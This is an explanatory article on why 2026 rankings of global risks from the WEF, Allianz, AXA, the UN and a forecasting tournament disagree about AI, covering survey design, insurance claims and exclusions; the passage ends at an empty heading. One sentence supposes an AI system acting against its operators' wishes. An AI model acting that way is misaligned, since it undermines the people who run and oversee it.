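# Why rankings of global risks disagree about AI

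## The rankings and where they place AI

A cross-domain risk ranking orders dangers of different kinds, such as war, climate change and artificial intelligence (AI), on one measure. Several large organisations publish one every year or two, and in 2026 they disagreed widely about AI. The World Economic Forum, the Geneva foundation that hosts the Davos meetings, ranked AI 30th of 33 risks over the next two years and 5th over the next ten in its *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026). The experts whom the French insurer AXA polled for Ipsos' *AXA Future Risks Report 2026* (2026) put AI first, ahead of climate change. Risk managers around the world put AI second, behind cyber incidents, in the yearly *Risk Barometer* from the German insurer Allianz (2026).

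AI's position on the two insurers' lists had also changed a lot in a year. It ranked fourth among AXA's experts in 2025 and tenth in the previous Allianz survey. On the World Economic Forum's (WEF) ten-year list, it rose only one place.

### Five kinds of exercise

Most of the lists reported in newspapers are perception surveys, which record how serious respondents think risks are, without estimating the risks from data or models. The WEF runs the best-known one, to help decision-makers in politics and business weigh current crises against longer-term ones. The United Nations runs another, the *Global Risk Report*, to help its member states decide where to cooperate. Neither body presents its list as a forecast. The WEF disclaims prediction in its preface, and the United Nations (2024) defended the method in its first edition by arguing that perceptions influence which actions governments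 and institutions take.

Insurers and business groups also publish their own lists of risks. Allianz, writing for companies, asks its customers, brokers, underwriters and claims staff which risks matter most to business. AXA, with the polling firm Ipsos, has published thirteen editions of a report on emerging risks that surveys both experts and the public. In 2026 the public ranked climate change first and AI second. These are also perception surveys, but they have a separate heading here because of who pays for them and because Allianz asks specifically about business.

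For government assessments, officials estimate how likely an emergency is and how much damage it would do, with help from scientists and intelligence analysts. They write for ministers, emergency services and local authorities. The United Kingdom's National Risk Register, for example, plots dangers on a grid of likelihood against impact. It is the public version of a longer, secret government assessment.

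In a forecasting tournament, researchers ask people for probabilities and reward accuracy where they can check it. The most important one for AI is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports its results and presents them as a way to inform high-stakes debates. About 170 people took part, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). Half were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate forecasts on short-run questions, and half were specialists who work on the risk in question.

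Finally, some lists set priorities. A priority is a judgement of where extra effort should go, and it depends on more than the size of a risk. Foundations and campaigners set priorities for donors, governments and the public, often without numbering the items. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) picks out five dangers: climate change, the collapse of biodiversity, weapons of mass destruction, AI in military decision-making and near-Earth asteroids. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) quotes a one-sentence statement that many prominent AI scientists signed in May 2023. The statement calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but does not rank AI above or below the other two.

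These kinds overlap. The UN's 2024 survey, for instance, included a priority-setting question. After rating all 28 risks, respondents picked the five that most deserved action by multilateral institutions and ranked them.

### AI's place in each

The table compares five of these exercises. The WEF has two rows because it asked about the current year differently from later years.

| Publisher | Date | Who answered | Question | Horizon | AI's place |
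|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum | January 2026 | 1,302 people from academia, business, government, international bodies and civil society | Which one risk is most likely to present a material global crisis? | 2026 | 8th of 33 |
| World Economic Forum | January 2026 | 1,105 people from the same sample | How severe is the likely impact of each risk, from 1 to 7? | Two years; ten years | 30th of 33; 5th of 33 |
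| Allianz | January 2026 | 3,338 customers, brokers, insurance staff and other risk professionals in 97 countries and territories | Which risks, up to three, are most important in an industry you know well? | The year ahead | 2nd |
| AXA, with Ipsos | October 2026 | Experts and members of the public | Which are the top emerging risks? | "Emerging" risks | 1st among experts; 2nd among the public |
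| United Nations | September 2026, with the 2024 edition beside it | 1,300 people in 155 countries (2024: 1,111 people in 136) | How likely and how severe is each risk? | To 2050 (2024 wording) | 2026: in the top ten in Europe and North America; 2024: 17th of 28 worldwide |
| Karger and colleagues | Tournament held in 2022 | About 170 superforecasters and specialists | How probable is each catastrophe? | Short run, and long run to 2100 | Probabilities, no ranks; specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, most of all about AI |

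The UN's key findings for 2026 describe a sharp rise in concern about AI and frontier technologies and again put inaction on climate change first among the 28 risks, but they give no worldwide rank for AI. *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk* (2026), a UN News story carried by allAfrica, adds that AI-related risks entered the top ten in Europe and North America. In 2024 they were in the top ten in only two other regions: North Africa and Western Asia, and Eastern and South-Eastern Asia. Europe and North America supplied 46 per cent of the 2024 respondents. If the 2026 sample is similar, AI has probably climbed well above 17th overall.

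One ranking of AI from the 2026 edition did circulate. Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026) reports that AI and frontier technologies placed 24th of 28 risks for preparedness, meaning that respondents thought multilateral institutions were readier to deal with 23 other risks. AI's low place is therefore bad news, though it would be reassuring in the ranking by importance.

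The same survey produced similar confusion about war. According to the UN News headline, the world fears major war more than any other risk, but the article reports that respondents rated inaction on climate change the most important risk overall. Xinhua specifies that war rose sixteen places in imminence, meaning how soon people expect it. The UN asks about importance, imminence, preparedness and the links between risks, and each produces its own ranking.

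The WEF also has a rarely quoted list of risks by country. Between March and June 2025, it asked more than 11,000 business leaders in 116 economies which five of 34 risks were most likely to threaten their own country over the next two years. AI came first in Germany, second in Ghana and fifth in Belgium, but was not in the top five in France, Canada or Brazil. The WEF's global respondents, surveyed a few months later, ranked AI 30th over the same two-year horizon.

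### What the rankings measure

Severity is how much harm a risk would do if it occurred. A house fire is more severe than a bicycle theft, however likely each is. Likelihood is the probability that a risk occurs within a stated period. If thieves take one in twenty of a town's bicycles each year, the likelihood that a given bicycle is stolen is 5 per cent a year.

Expected loss is the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. A £600 bicycle with a one-in-twenty chance of being stolen in a given year has an expected loss of £30 a year. A £300,000 house with a one-in-3,000 chance of burning down has an expected loss of £100 a year. The bicycle ranks first by likelihood, and the house ranks first by severity and by expected loss. But if the true chance of a fire is one in 15,000, the expected loss on the house falls to £20, below the bicycle's. Insurers can get the chance of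 a house fire from their records. There are no such records for a danger that has never happened, so the ranking may depend on a probability that people have to judge for themselves.

The time horizon is the period a ranking covers, such as one year, ten years or the rest of the century. A statement of likelihood has no definite meaning without a horizon, because the chance of an event depends on the period considered. If a roof has the same 2 per cent chance of leaking every year, the chance of at least one leak over thirty years is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45 per cent.

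The remaining terms concern the very worst outcomes, and their technical meanings are more precise than their everyday ones. The WEF defines a "global risk" fairly loosely, as an event that would harm a significant proportion of the world's economy, population or natural resources. Its list includes inflation and labour shortages. The 2022 tournament defined a global catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, or over 800 million people. The Covid-19 pandemic killed well under 1 per cent of humanity, even on high estimates.

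In the same tournament, extinction means a fall in the human population to below 5,000. Researchers set the threshold above zero because a population that small might never recover.

Existential catastrophe is a broader term than extinction. It also covers any other permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential, such as a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. Writers often use the two terms interchangeably. For example, *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper on AI and economic growth, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 estimate of about one in six as a probability of human extinction by 2100. Ord was estimating existential catastrophe over the next hundred years, so his figure is not directly comparable with the tournament's probabilities of extinction.

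### Order and distance

A ranking shows the order of risks but not how far apart they are. The UN's 2024 edition is unusual in also printing the scores behind its ranks. Each risk's importance score combines respondents' ratings of its likelihood and severity. Inaction on climate change scored highest, at 37.2, and a space-based event such as a solar storm or an asteroid impact scored lowest, at 23.4. AI and frontier technologies ranked 17th, with a score of 31.0.

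AI's score was almost level with its neighbours' scores. Weapons of mass destruction were one place higher with 31.1, and the two risks just below AI both scored 30.8. With another 1.2 points, AI would have passed five risks and finished 12th, just ahead of a new pandemic and the collapse of the rule of law. At the top of the table, the same 1.2 points separated climate inaction from large-scale pollution, one place apart. The scores show that respondents put AI in a crowded middle group, clearly below climate change and clearly above solar storms. This is a weaker conclusion than its rank of 17th out of 28 suggests, which is that AI is a second-rank danger.

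A high rank can also be misleading. AI came 8th on the WEF's list for 2026, but only 4 per cent of respondents chose it. Geoeconomic confrontation, the WEF's name for conflict through sanctions, tariffs and investment controls, came first with 18 per cent. In the Allianz survey, AI is second but ten percentage points behind cyber incidents, the widest lead cyber has ever had.

A first place may also understate the gap. In Ord's estimate, AI accounts for about 10 of the 16.7 percentage points of total risk, more than all other dangers combined. A ranking of the same dangers would put AI first without showing how far ahead it is. Probabilities show the size of such gaps, which is one reason to prefer a tournament's output to a survey's. But tournament participants must give probabilities for events with no precedent, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge limits on how well even skilled forecasters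 can do this.

Published rankings for 2026 place AI anywhere from 1st to 30th. This spread could have two causes. The publishers may have asked different questions, so people who fully agree about AI could still rank it differently. Or the respondents may hold different beliefs about AI and would disagree even if they were all asked the same question.

Rankings can disagree because they ask different questions or because they ask different people. The WEF's 30th and 5th places for AI come from the same survey of the same people, and only the number of years they were asked about changed. In the 2022 tournament, specialists and superforecasters answered identical questions. They had four months and a financial incentive to persuade one another, but finished about as far apart as they had started. Most comparisons between published rankings change both the question and the people, so it is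 hard to tell how much of the gap between AXA's experts, who put AI first, and the WEF's respondents, who put it 30th, comes from what each group was asked and how much from what each group believes AI will do.

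## Whose losses are being ranked

Allianz asks its respondents about dangers to business, and the WEF asks about dangers to the world. One event can be serious for a company and negligible for the world, so AI's rank can change depending on who bears the loss, even if nobody's view of AI changes. Most published lists cover losses to a single firm, an insurer's portfolio (all the policies it has sold), a country, or humanity.

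Suppose that 10,000 firms in one country use the same AI model to price their orders. A faulty update makes the model charge too little, and nobody notices for a week. The firms lose £200,000 each on average, or £2 billion in total. One insurer covers 2,000 of these firms and pays each firm's losses above the first £50,000, so it owes 2,000 × £150,000, or £300 million. The table compares each loss with the size of whoever bears it, using invented but plausible figures.

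| Bearer | Loss | Size of the bearer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm | £200,000 | Yearly profit of £1 million | 20% |
| The insurer | £300 million | Yearly premiums of £400 million | 75% |
| The country | Up to £2 billion | Economy of £3 trillion | 0.07% |
| Humanity | No deaths | 8 billion people | 0% |

The insurer would put this event at the top of its list, and the firm would put it fairly high. A finance ministry would barely notice it. The country's real loss is well below £2 billion, because customers who paid too little gained much of what the firms lost. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, which counted deaths, the event would not register.

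### What companies mean by AI risk

In Allianz Commercial's *Allianz Risk Barometer 2026* (2026), 32 per cent of respondents chose "Artificial intelligence", which was listed with the examples of implementation challenges, liability exposures, and misinformation or disinformation. Each respondent had up to three votes. AI had ranked between 10th and 14th in the previous five years.

The worries behind those votes are mostly about running a company. Respondents mentioned failed systems, errors that spread through automated workflows, fines under new regulations, biased decisions about customers or staff, and brand damage from false content. Some of the risk comes from using too little AI. Most organisations are still running pilots, and Allianz warns that a firm stuck at that stage spends more and more for little return. If such a firm loses customers to a quicker rival, its owners are poorer,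 but the country may not be, because the rival has gained the sales.

AI's second place also does not mean that respondents thought it was doing more harm than good, since a manager can reasonably put a profitable technology near the top of a list of things to watch. Of the 1,084 who answered a separate question about AI's effect on their industry, 44 per cent saw more benefits than risks and 19 per cent saw more risks than benefits.

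The entry's wording allows a respondent to vote for AI because it might kill everyone, but a company's list gives that danger little weight, for two reasons. First, a firm's loss has a ceiling, because shareholders in a limited company can lose no more than they put in. If a firm is worth £50 million, a fire that destroys it costs the owners £50 million, and so does a catastrophe that destroys every other firm as well. A ranking of losses to that firm would put the fire first if it were even slightly more likely, whereas a ranking of losses to humanity would put the catastrophe far ahead even if it were a thousand times less likely.

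The second reason is that companies draw up these lists to decide what to do. Allianz's respondents reported that they were improving their oversight of AI models, training employees and writing plans for AI failures. None of this would protect a firm if the whole economy collapsed, and no insurer would be left to pay its claim. Allianz did ask about extreme scenarios for the next five years, and almost a fifth of respondents chose a breakthrough in quantum computing that would make current encryption obsolete. Most companies would survive that, though at great expense.

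### High in the survey, low in the claims

In July 2026, Allianz's *AI Risk* compared the insurer's survey with its customers' claims. AI ranked second in the survey, but would not have been among the most significant causes of loss on claims data alone. A report by Allianz Commercial in November found that, on the same basis, AI would not be among the top 20 causes of loss for commercial insurers, according to the press release reprinted in LiveNews.co.nz's *Allianz* (2026).

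In July, Allianz gave two main reasons for the gap. AI's part in a loss is often hard to prove, and losses from a new technology tend to occur some time after companies adopt it.

The November report gives more detail on the first reason. Hinton (2026) reports in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* that most insurers have no system for tracking claims that involve AI. Employees use public AI tools without telling anyone, and claims handlers file the resulting losses under cyber, product liability or directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance, which covers lawsuits against a company's managers.

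Allianz now sorts AI losses into four types. A direct loss comes from the AI system's own mistake, as when a truck-crash victim alleged that a driver-assistance system had missed a vehicle in its blind spot. An AI-related loss has a wider cause, and the main example is investors suing a company for "AI washing", or exaggerating its use of AI. AI-accelerated losses come from criminals using AI, as when a deepfake video call cost the engineering firm Arup £20 million in 2024. In an AI-dependency loss, something else fails and reliance on AI makes the damage worse. Allianz handled one such case for a large retailer after an outage hit the platform that ran the retailer's AI forecasting and stock systems. Its warehouses had to switch to paper, workers picked the wrong products, and deliveries ran late.

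These examples show that some AI losses are in other categories, but not that those losses are large. Allianz Commercial ranks AI one place above business interruption, the loss of income when a firm cannot operate. In October 2026, it published an analysis of almost 8,000 business interruption claims from five years, worth almost €7 billion, or about €1.4 billion a year. The AI claims it is tracking are worth millions of euros. The press release suggests that cases like the truck crash and the AI-washing lawsuits could cost the whole industry about $100 million, and Hinton reads this as the cost of each case. On either reading, the hidden claims would have to be many times larger than the visible ones for AI to belong beside business interruption. Hidden claims could close some of that gap. The FBI put Americans' losses from AI-related cybercrime at $893 million in 2025, but that is the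 total for a whole country, and insurers will have paid only part of it.

Better records would not settle the matter either, because it is unclear how much of a loss to assign to AI. Suppose fraud costs a group of companies £100 million a year, and the cost rises to £130 million when criminals start using AI for all of it. AI was involved in £130 million of losses but added only £30 million. An insurer that labels claims by AI's involvement would record £130 million and miss any losses that AI prevented. Allianz's claims analysis found that organisations with AI tools for prevention and detection had materially lower costs from data breaches and interruptions.

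Lawsuit figures give more support to Allianz's second reason, the delay. Investors filed seven AI-related securities class actions in the United States in 2023, 16 in 2025 and 22 in the first eight months of 2026. The 2026 figure comes from a different tracker, so the comparison is a little loose, but the direction is clear. Artists and media companies had also filed 115 intellectual property lawsuits against AI developers by the middle of 2026. Such cases take years to be decided or settled, so today's claims payments would be low even if the eventual bill were high.

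Allianz also cites a database of AI incidents from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which recorded 179 incidents in 2023 and 453 in 2025. This is weaker evidence, because AI use grew quickly over the same period and journalists paid it more attention, so the number of incidents could more than double even if each use of AI became safer. The count also gives a trivial incident the same weight as a disaster.

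Low claims are consistent with the argument from delay whether or not a wave of losses is coming, so they don't support it. In July, Allianz named no earlier technology as a precedent and gave no date by which claims should have risen. Its November report adds a poll of 250 D&O professionals in 25 countries, of whom 86 per cent expect AI-related claims to have a major impact on their field. The poll is more informed opinion, but the question was whether claims bear such opinions out.

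Another reason, which Allianz does not stress, is that many of the losses its respondents worry about would never lead to a claim. Ordinary business insurance does not pay for a disappointing software project, a shortage of skilled staff or customers lost to a competitor. So part of the gap between the survey and the claims will probably remain, however well insurers label their files and however long they wait. AI could be a firm's second most important risk and still be a small one for its insurer.

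### Why AI is hard to insure

Insurers can price a risk most easily when losses are independent of one another, past losses are on record and the largest possible loss is limited. AI makes all three conditions harder to meet.

Independence means that one customer's loss does not make another's more likely. The insurer from the first example has 2,000 customers, each with a one-in-20 chance per year of an AI error that costs the insurer £150,000. If the errors are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, or £15 million, and a year with more than 130 claims is very rare. If instead all 2,000 customers use the same model, and the error hits either all of them or none of them in a given year, the average cost is still £15 million a year. But the insurer pays nothing in 19 years out of 20 and £300 million in the other. Each customer faces the same risk in both cases and has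 no reason to rank it differently, but the insurer might survive the first case comfortably and go bankrupt in the second.

Hurricanes also hit many customers at once, but insurers cope by selling policies in other regions and by buying reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. A fault in a widely used AI model would not be confined to one region. Michael Bruch, who heads risk consulting at Allianz Commercial, warns that "an issue with one model could become a worldwide issue". *Interconnected systemic risks highlight need to expand ILS capacity* (Willard, 2026) reports on a joint analysis by the reinsurer Swiss Re's research institute and the London School of Economics, which found that AI and supply chains are opening new pathways for systemic risk. ILS are insurance-linked securities, through which investors take on part of insurers' catastrophe losses in return for interest.

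There are few records of past losses from AI. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents underwriters at the Lloyd's insurance market in London, had no market data on AI claims in mid-2025, so it asked its members which scenarios worried them most, such as an AI system giving a professional firm's clients wrong advice, and how large the losses might be. Insurers were using a perception survey for a job they normally do with claims data. Records will accumulate, but they may become outdated faster than records of house fires, because the error rate of one AI model may be a poor guide to that of its replacement.

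Insurers normally limit their largest possible loss by writing a maximum payment into each policy. This works less well if one event leads to claims on several policies. In the pricing example, suppose that shareholders sue the directors of 200 of the 2,000 insured firms, and that the same insurer pays £2 million on each lawsuit under D&O policies. That adds £400 million to the original £300 million. Many insurers may not know how exposed they are to this. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most insurers' policies did not mention AI in September 2026, and that there was no clear standard for whether they covered it.

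An AI catastrophe that killed a large share of humanity would fail all three conditions, because it would strike every customer, has no precedent and would cost more than the entire insurance industry owns. Insurance claims therefore give no information about its probability, and AI's low place in the claims data is not evidence against ranking it first as a threat to humanity.

### Insurers' exclusions

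Many US insurers are preparing to exclude AI from their policies. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three standard clauses from ISO, a subsidiary of the data company Verisk that drafts wording for insurers to adopt. All three concern generative AI, which produces text, images or code.

The broadest clause removes cover under a general liability policy for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the last applies to injuries and damage from a company's products or finished work. Either of the first two could remove cover for a firm whose chatbot defamed a competitor. The three clauses probably would not apply to the driver-assistance system in the truck crash, since it detects vehicles and does not generate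 anything.

Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends clients in insurance disputes, told Jergler that insurers were increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use the clauses, but that nobody would know how widely they applied them until customers renewed their policies. By August there were 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force (Rosanes, 2026, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*). No state-licensed insurer was selling a replacement for the lost cover. In October, the insurance broker WTW reported that clients were questioning whether their policies covered losses from generative AI (Rosanes, 2026, *AI tops AXA's risk ranking*). The same month, John Doyle, the chief executive of Marsh, another large broker, argued that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies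 Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

Exclusions make the claims data even less useful as a measure of AI risk. When an insurer excludes a loss, the firm pays for it and the insurer has no claim to record. If insurers judged AI too dangerous to cover, it could therefore stay near the bottom of their lists of losses while rising on their customers' lists.

Insurers act on their views when they exclude AI risks, unlike people answering a survey, but the exclusions show that insurers are uneasy, not that they expect large losses. An insurer may exclude a risk it thinks is probably small if it cannot tell how large the risk might become. The exclusion also costs the insurer little if customers were never paying extra for AI cover.

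### How a reinsurer classes AI

Swiss Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, publishes a yearly report on emerging risks called SONAR. Swiss Re selects risks for their novelty, momentum or urgency to insurers, and *SONAR 2025* (Swiss Re, 2025) lists eight. AI is not a separate entry, but it appears within two of them: insurance fraud, which deepfakes and AI make easier, and new technology in health services. Both are in the short-term group, alongside drones, extreme heat and the spread of fungi. The report puts digital technology as a whole on a separate list of structural risks and describes it as "mostly a liability insurance story".

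This classification suits a company that needs to know which of its policies will pay out. Swiss Re marks each risk as high, medium or low for parts of its business such as property, liability, and life and health. Swiss Re does not rank AI separately, but that is no sign that it thinks AI is unimportant. Swiss Re Institute's *AI adoption is reshaping the risk landscape* (2026) treats AI as a force in the whole economy and identifies the pace and concentration of the AI boom as sources of new risk.

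Insurance professionals do rank AI highly when they can choose it directly. The *19th Annual Survey of Emerging Risks* (Bean and Hall, 2026) reports that AI, financial volatility and geopolitical shifts were the leading near-term and long-term concerns of people in insurance and finance. Two American actuarial societies, whose members calculate risks for insurers, produced the survey.

### Do insurers gain from the rankings?

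Insurers sell protection against the dangers they rank, so they have a reason to make those dangers look serious. Two findings from AXA's surveys also suit insurers. *In the face of global fragmentation, insurers are pillars of resilience* (2025), AXA's press release for the previous year's survey, reported that 89 per cent of experts and 72 per cent of the public thought insurers would have a decisive role in managing emerging risks, against 61 per cent for national authorities. In the 2026 edition, only 9 per cent of the experts who named AI as a top risk thought that the authorities were well prepared for it.

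AXA's partner, Ipsos, is independent and has a reputation to protect, which is good reason to doubt that AXA invented or distorted the numbers. It is weaker reassurance about which topics the survey covers and which findings go into the headline, since the report is a joint product of the two companies. Allianz is less protected from such criticism because some of the people it polls sell insurance.

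Even so, commercial interest cannot explain much of AI's rise. AXA and Allianz had the same interest in worrying their customers in 2025 as in 2026, yet AI climbed steeply in both surveys between those years. An insurer that wanted to frighten people would also gain from making every risk look worse, which would not change the ranking. AI would be an odd choice for an insurer that wanted to favour risks it could sell policies against, because insurers are writing exclusions for it. The business leaders who put AI first among threats to Germany were surveyed by the WEF, which does not sell insurance.

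Commercial interest may have more influence on how insurers explain their results. Allianz published claims data that made its own survey look exaggerated, which a company intent only on selling policies might have withheld. But it also called the known AI losses "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg" and advised companies to prepare for more. Allianz sells cyber, D&O and liability insurance, so it benefits if customers believe this warning, which may still be true. Hinton reports that Allianz is building a system to track AI claims by cause across all its types of insurance. If it publishes the totals every year, outsiders will be able to check whether the larger losses appear.

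## What counts as an AI risk on a list of risks

People who design a risk survey decide what counts as an AI risk when they write the list that respondents will see. Deepfake fraud, for example, could go under AI, cybercrime or ordinary crime. If the designers put most of AI's harms under other headings, the AI entry covers only what remains, and it may rank low even among people who are very worried about AI.

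### Four versions of the AI entry

The World Economic Forum (WEF) defines its entry, "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies", as the negative consequences, intended or unintended, of advances in AI and related capabilities for "individuals, businesses, ecosystems and/or economies". Almost any harm from AI could fit. Most of the WEF's 33 definitions give examples of the harm, but this one does not, so respondents have to think of their own.

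The United Nations' *UN Global Risk Report* groups AI with other technologies under "Negative Outcomes of AI and Frontier Technologies". Its 2024 definition is close to the WEF's but adds growing inequality, bias, conflict and misinformation as examples. Three of these also have their own entries on the UN's list, so a respondent could reasonably count an AI-generated hoax under AI, misinformation or both.

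The UN's title, which pairs AI with other frontier technologies, may also have lowered AI's rank. The WEF asks about the two separately, and its respondents ranked AI 5th and the other technologies 25th over a ten-year horizon. If the UN's respondents hold similar views, AI alone would probably score higher than the pair. The effect may be small, though, because the UN's definition mentions no technology except AI and "related technological capabilities".

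AXA's entry is "AI and Big Data", which also covers worries about privacy and surveillance. In AXA's *2024 Future Risks Report* (2024), people who chose the entry were most concerned about threats to human rights and interests. On the WEF's list, the same people might have chosen "Erosion of human rights and/or civic freedoms", which includes privacy and discrimination, or "Censorship and surveillance". AXA's list is also shorter than the WEF's, with 25 risks in 2025 according to Ipsos' *AXA Future Risks Report 2025* (2025). A shorter list tends to have broader entries, and a broad entry attracts more votes.

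Allianz calls its entry "Artificial intelligence" and includes misinformation among the examples. A manager's fear of fake videos of the company's products would therefore count toward AI in the Allianz survey but toward misinformation on the WEF's list.

All four publishers list cyberattacks separately from AI. The table shows where the WEF and the UN, which publish full definitions, put six kinds of harm that AI can cause or worsen.

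| Harm | WEF, 2026 | UN, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| False information | Misinformation and disinformation | Mis- and disinformation; also an example under AI |
| Cyberattacks | Cyber insecurity | Breakdown in cybersecurity |
| Jobs lost to automation | Lack of economic opportunity or unemployment | No entry for unemployment |
| War and weapons | State-based armed conflict; biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards | Large-scale war; weapons of mass destruction; conflict is also an example under AI |
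| Concentration of power | Concentration of strategic resources and technologies | Technology-driven power concentration |
| Biased decisions | Erosion of human rights and/or civic freedoms | An example under AI |

Many of these entries rank well above AI. On the WEF's two-year list, misinformation is 2nd, armed conflict 5th, cyber insecurity 6th and unemployment 13th, while AI is 30th. In the UN's 2024 ranking, misinformation was 3rd, cybersecurity 14th, AI 17th and power concentration 19th.

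The United Nations summarises its 2026 survey results as showing a sharp rise in concern about AI and frontier technologies, "including the risk of power concentration". But the survey asked about power concentration separately, and Xinhua reports a separate preparedness rank for each entry. A newspaper could fairly report the summary as a finding about AI, although some of the concern came from the power concentration entry.

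### Why AI came 30th on the WEF's two-year list

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* offers two explanations. Respondents may think that AI's dangers are some years away, or they may count those dangers under risks that already seem pressing, for example misinformation or armed conflict.

WEF respondents rate every risk from 1 to 7 on this question, so a high score for misinformation does not lower AI's score. Someone who thinks that AI is making misinformation much worse could give both a 7. The other entries would lower AI's score only if respondents rated AI just on the harms that have no entry of their own. Some probably do this, since misinformation, cyber insecurity and unemployment are on the same form.

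The ten-year ranking suggests that separate entries for misinformation and cyber insecurity explain only part of AI's lower two-year rank. Those entries and the definitions were the same for both periods, yet AI rose to 5th over ten years. If respondents were setting aside those harms, they must have expected AI's remaining harms to become much worse after 2028. In answer to another question, 32 per cent of respondents expected a calm or stable technological outlook over two years, but only 18 per cent did over ten. This fits the idea that AI's dangers seem distant, but it is only indirect evidence because the question covered all technology.

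### Splitting and merging votes

When respondents choose only one risk, separate entries take votes from each other. Suppose 100 people each pick the risk that worries them most. Thirty are worried about AI's effects, but only five of them choose AI itself. Eleven choose misinformation, eight choose cyberattack, and six choose unemployment because they expect AI to take jobs. Of the other 70, who are not thinking about AI, 24 choose war, 18 climate change, 11 recession, seven a pandemic, six misinformation and four cyberattack.

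| Entry | Votes as cast | AI worries moved to AI | Four entries merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 5 (8th) | 30 (1st) | 40 (1st) |
| War | 24 (1st) | 24 (2nd) | 24 (2nd) |
| Climate change | 18 (2nd) | 18 (3rd) | 18 (3rd) |
| Misinformation | 17 (3rd) | 6 (6th) | Merged into AI |
| Cyberattack | 12 (4th) | 4 (7th) | Merged into AI |
| Recession | 11 (5th) | 11 (4th) | 11 (4th) |
| Pandemic | 7 (6th) | 7 (5th) | 7 (5th) |
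| Unemployment | 6 (7th) | 0 | Merged into AI |

Merging the four entries moves AI from last place to first, although nobody has changed their mind. It also overstates concern about AI, because it includes the ten people who chose misinformation or cyberattack for other reasons. A publisher can separate those ten from the people worried about AI only by asking respondents why they made their choice. The WEF lets people explain their choice for the current year in a text box, but it ranks the risks by counting votes.

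The WEF's actual figures for the current year allow a rough version of the same exercise. In the 2026 edition, 4 per cent of respondents chose AI, 7 per cent misinformation, 3 per cent cyber insecurity, 2 per cent unemployment and 2 per cent the concentration of resources and technologies. These add up to 18 per cent, the same as geoeconomic confrontation, which came first. That total is an upper limit on AI's share, since many people worry about propaganda or hacking without thinking of AI. But if a third of the people who chose the other four entries had AI in mind, moving their votes to AI would give it almost 9 per cent and lift it from 8th place to 3rd, just ahead of extreme weather. The published percentages are rounded, so that lead is uncertain.

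Allianz's respondents have up to three votes, which reduces the problem but lets one worry count twice. A manager who fears hackers with AI tools can vote for both cyber incidents and AI, which Allianz describes as "closely linked" perils, and so help to put both at the top of the list.

In a survey where respondents rate every risk, splitting a subject into several risks can give it more of the top places. Half of the WEF's top ten risks for the next ten years are environmental. Three of them (extreme weather, biodiversity loss and critical change to Earth systems) rank above AI, as does misinformation. If the WEF replaced those three with a single entry on climate and nature, and that entry still came first, AI would rise from 5th to 3rd with the same score. Merging misinformation into AI could move AI up another place.

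### Is AI a risk or a driver?

A driver is a condition that makes other dangers more likely or more harmful. Health statisticians list lung cancer and heart disease as causes of death, and smoking as a risk factor for both. They would not rank smoking against lung cancer in a single table of deaths, because many deaths would be counted twice. AI is a driver when it helps a criminal write malicious software, but it is closer to a direct cause when a hospital's AI system recommends the wrong dose.

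The WEF has a formal category for drivers, which it calls "structural forces". These are long-term shifts that can change how fast and how far risks spread but are not risks themselves. The four are technological acceleration, climate change, changes in geopolitical power and changes in population. AI's progress falls under technological acceleration, but AI also has its own entry among the risks.

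The WEF's list has an entry for AI, but respondents cannot choose "adverse outcomes of climate change", only its effects, such as heatwaves, collapsing ice sheets and shortages of food and water. To treat the two alike, the WEF could delete the AI entry and leave misinformation, cyber insecurity, unemployment and the rest, or it could add a general climate entry, which would probably rank near the top. A comparison between AI and "the climate" on the WEF's list therefore compares opinions of a technology with opinions of several specific disasters.

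One argument for a separate AI entry is that some harms have no other place on the list. The WEF has no other entry for an AI system that acts against its operators' wishes, or for thousands of firms making the same bad decision because they use the same model. Without an AI entry, respondents who feared these harms most could record them only in the space for risks missing from the list. A separate entry is also useful to governments, because officials who saw only hacking, fraud and propaganda on a list might not notice that AI can contribute to all three, and that one measure, such as testing AI models before release, could reduce several kinds of harm.

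The argument for treating AI as a driver is that people mostly suffer from particular harms, which existing institutions deal with. Banks fight fraud whether or not the criminals use AI, and the best defence against an AI-assisted cyberattack may be the same software update that stops an ordinary one. The AI entry is also so broad that respondents may be rating different things. One person might give it a 6 because of job losses and another because of human extinction, and their average would not measure concern about either. Some governments class AI as a long-running risk instead of a possible emergency, for partly similar reasons.

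The main disadvantage of the driver approach is that a driver gets no rank. The WEF can leave climate change off its list without much loss because readers recognise floods and melting ice as climate risks. AI's effects are harder to recognise, so a reader who sees misinformation in 2nd place cannot tell how much of the concern is about AI.

The UN's survey provides some evidence about whether people see AI as a driver of other risks. In 2024, the UN asked respondents how risks were connected and listed the ten with the strongest links to others. The list included misinformation and cybersecurity breakdown but not AI and frontier technologies. Respondents may have thought that AI had little effect on other risks. They may equally have counted AI's effects under the risks it worsens, such as misinformation and cyberattacks, since the UN did not ask what caused those to rise.

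### Double counting

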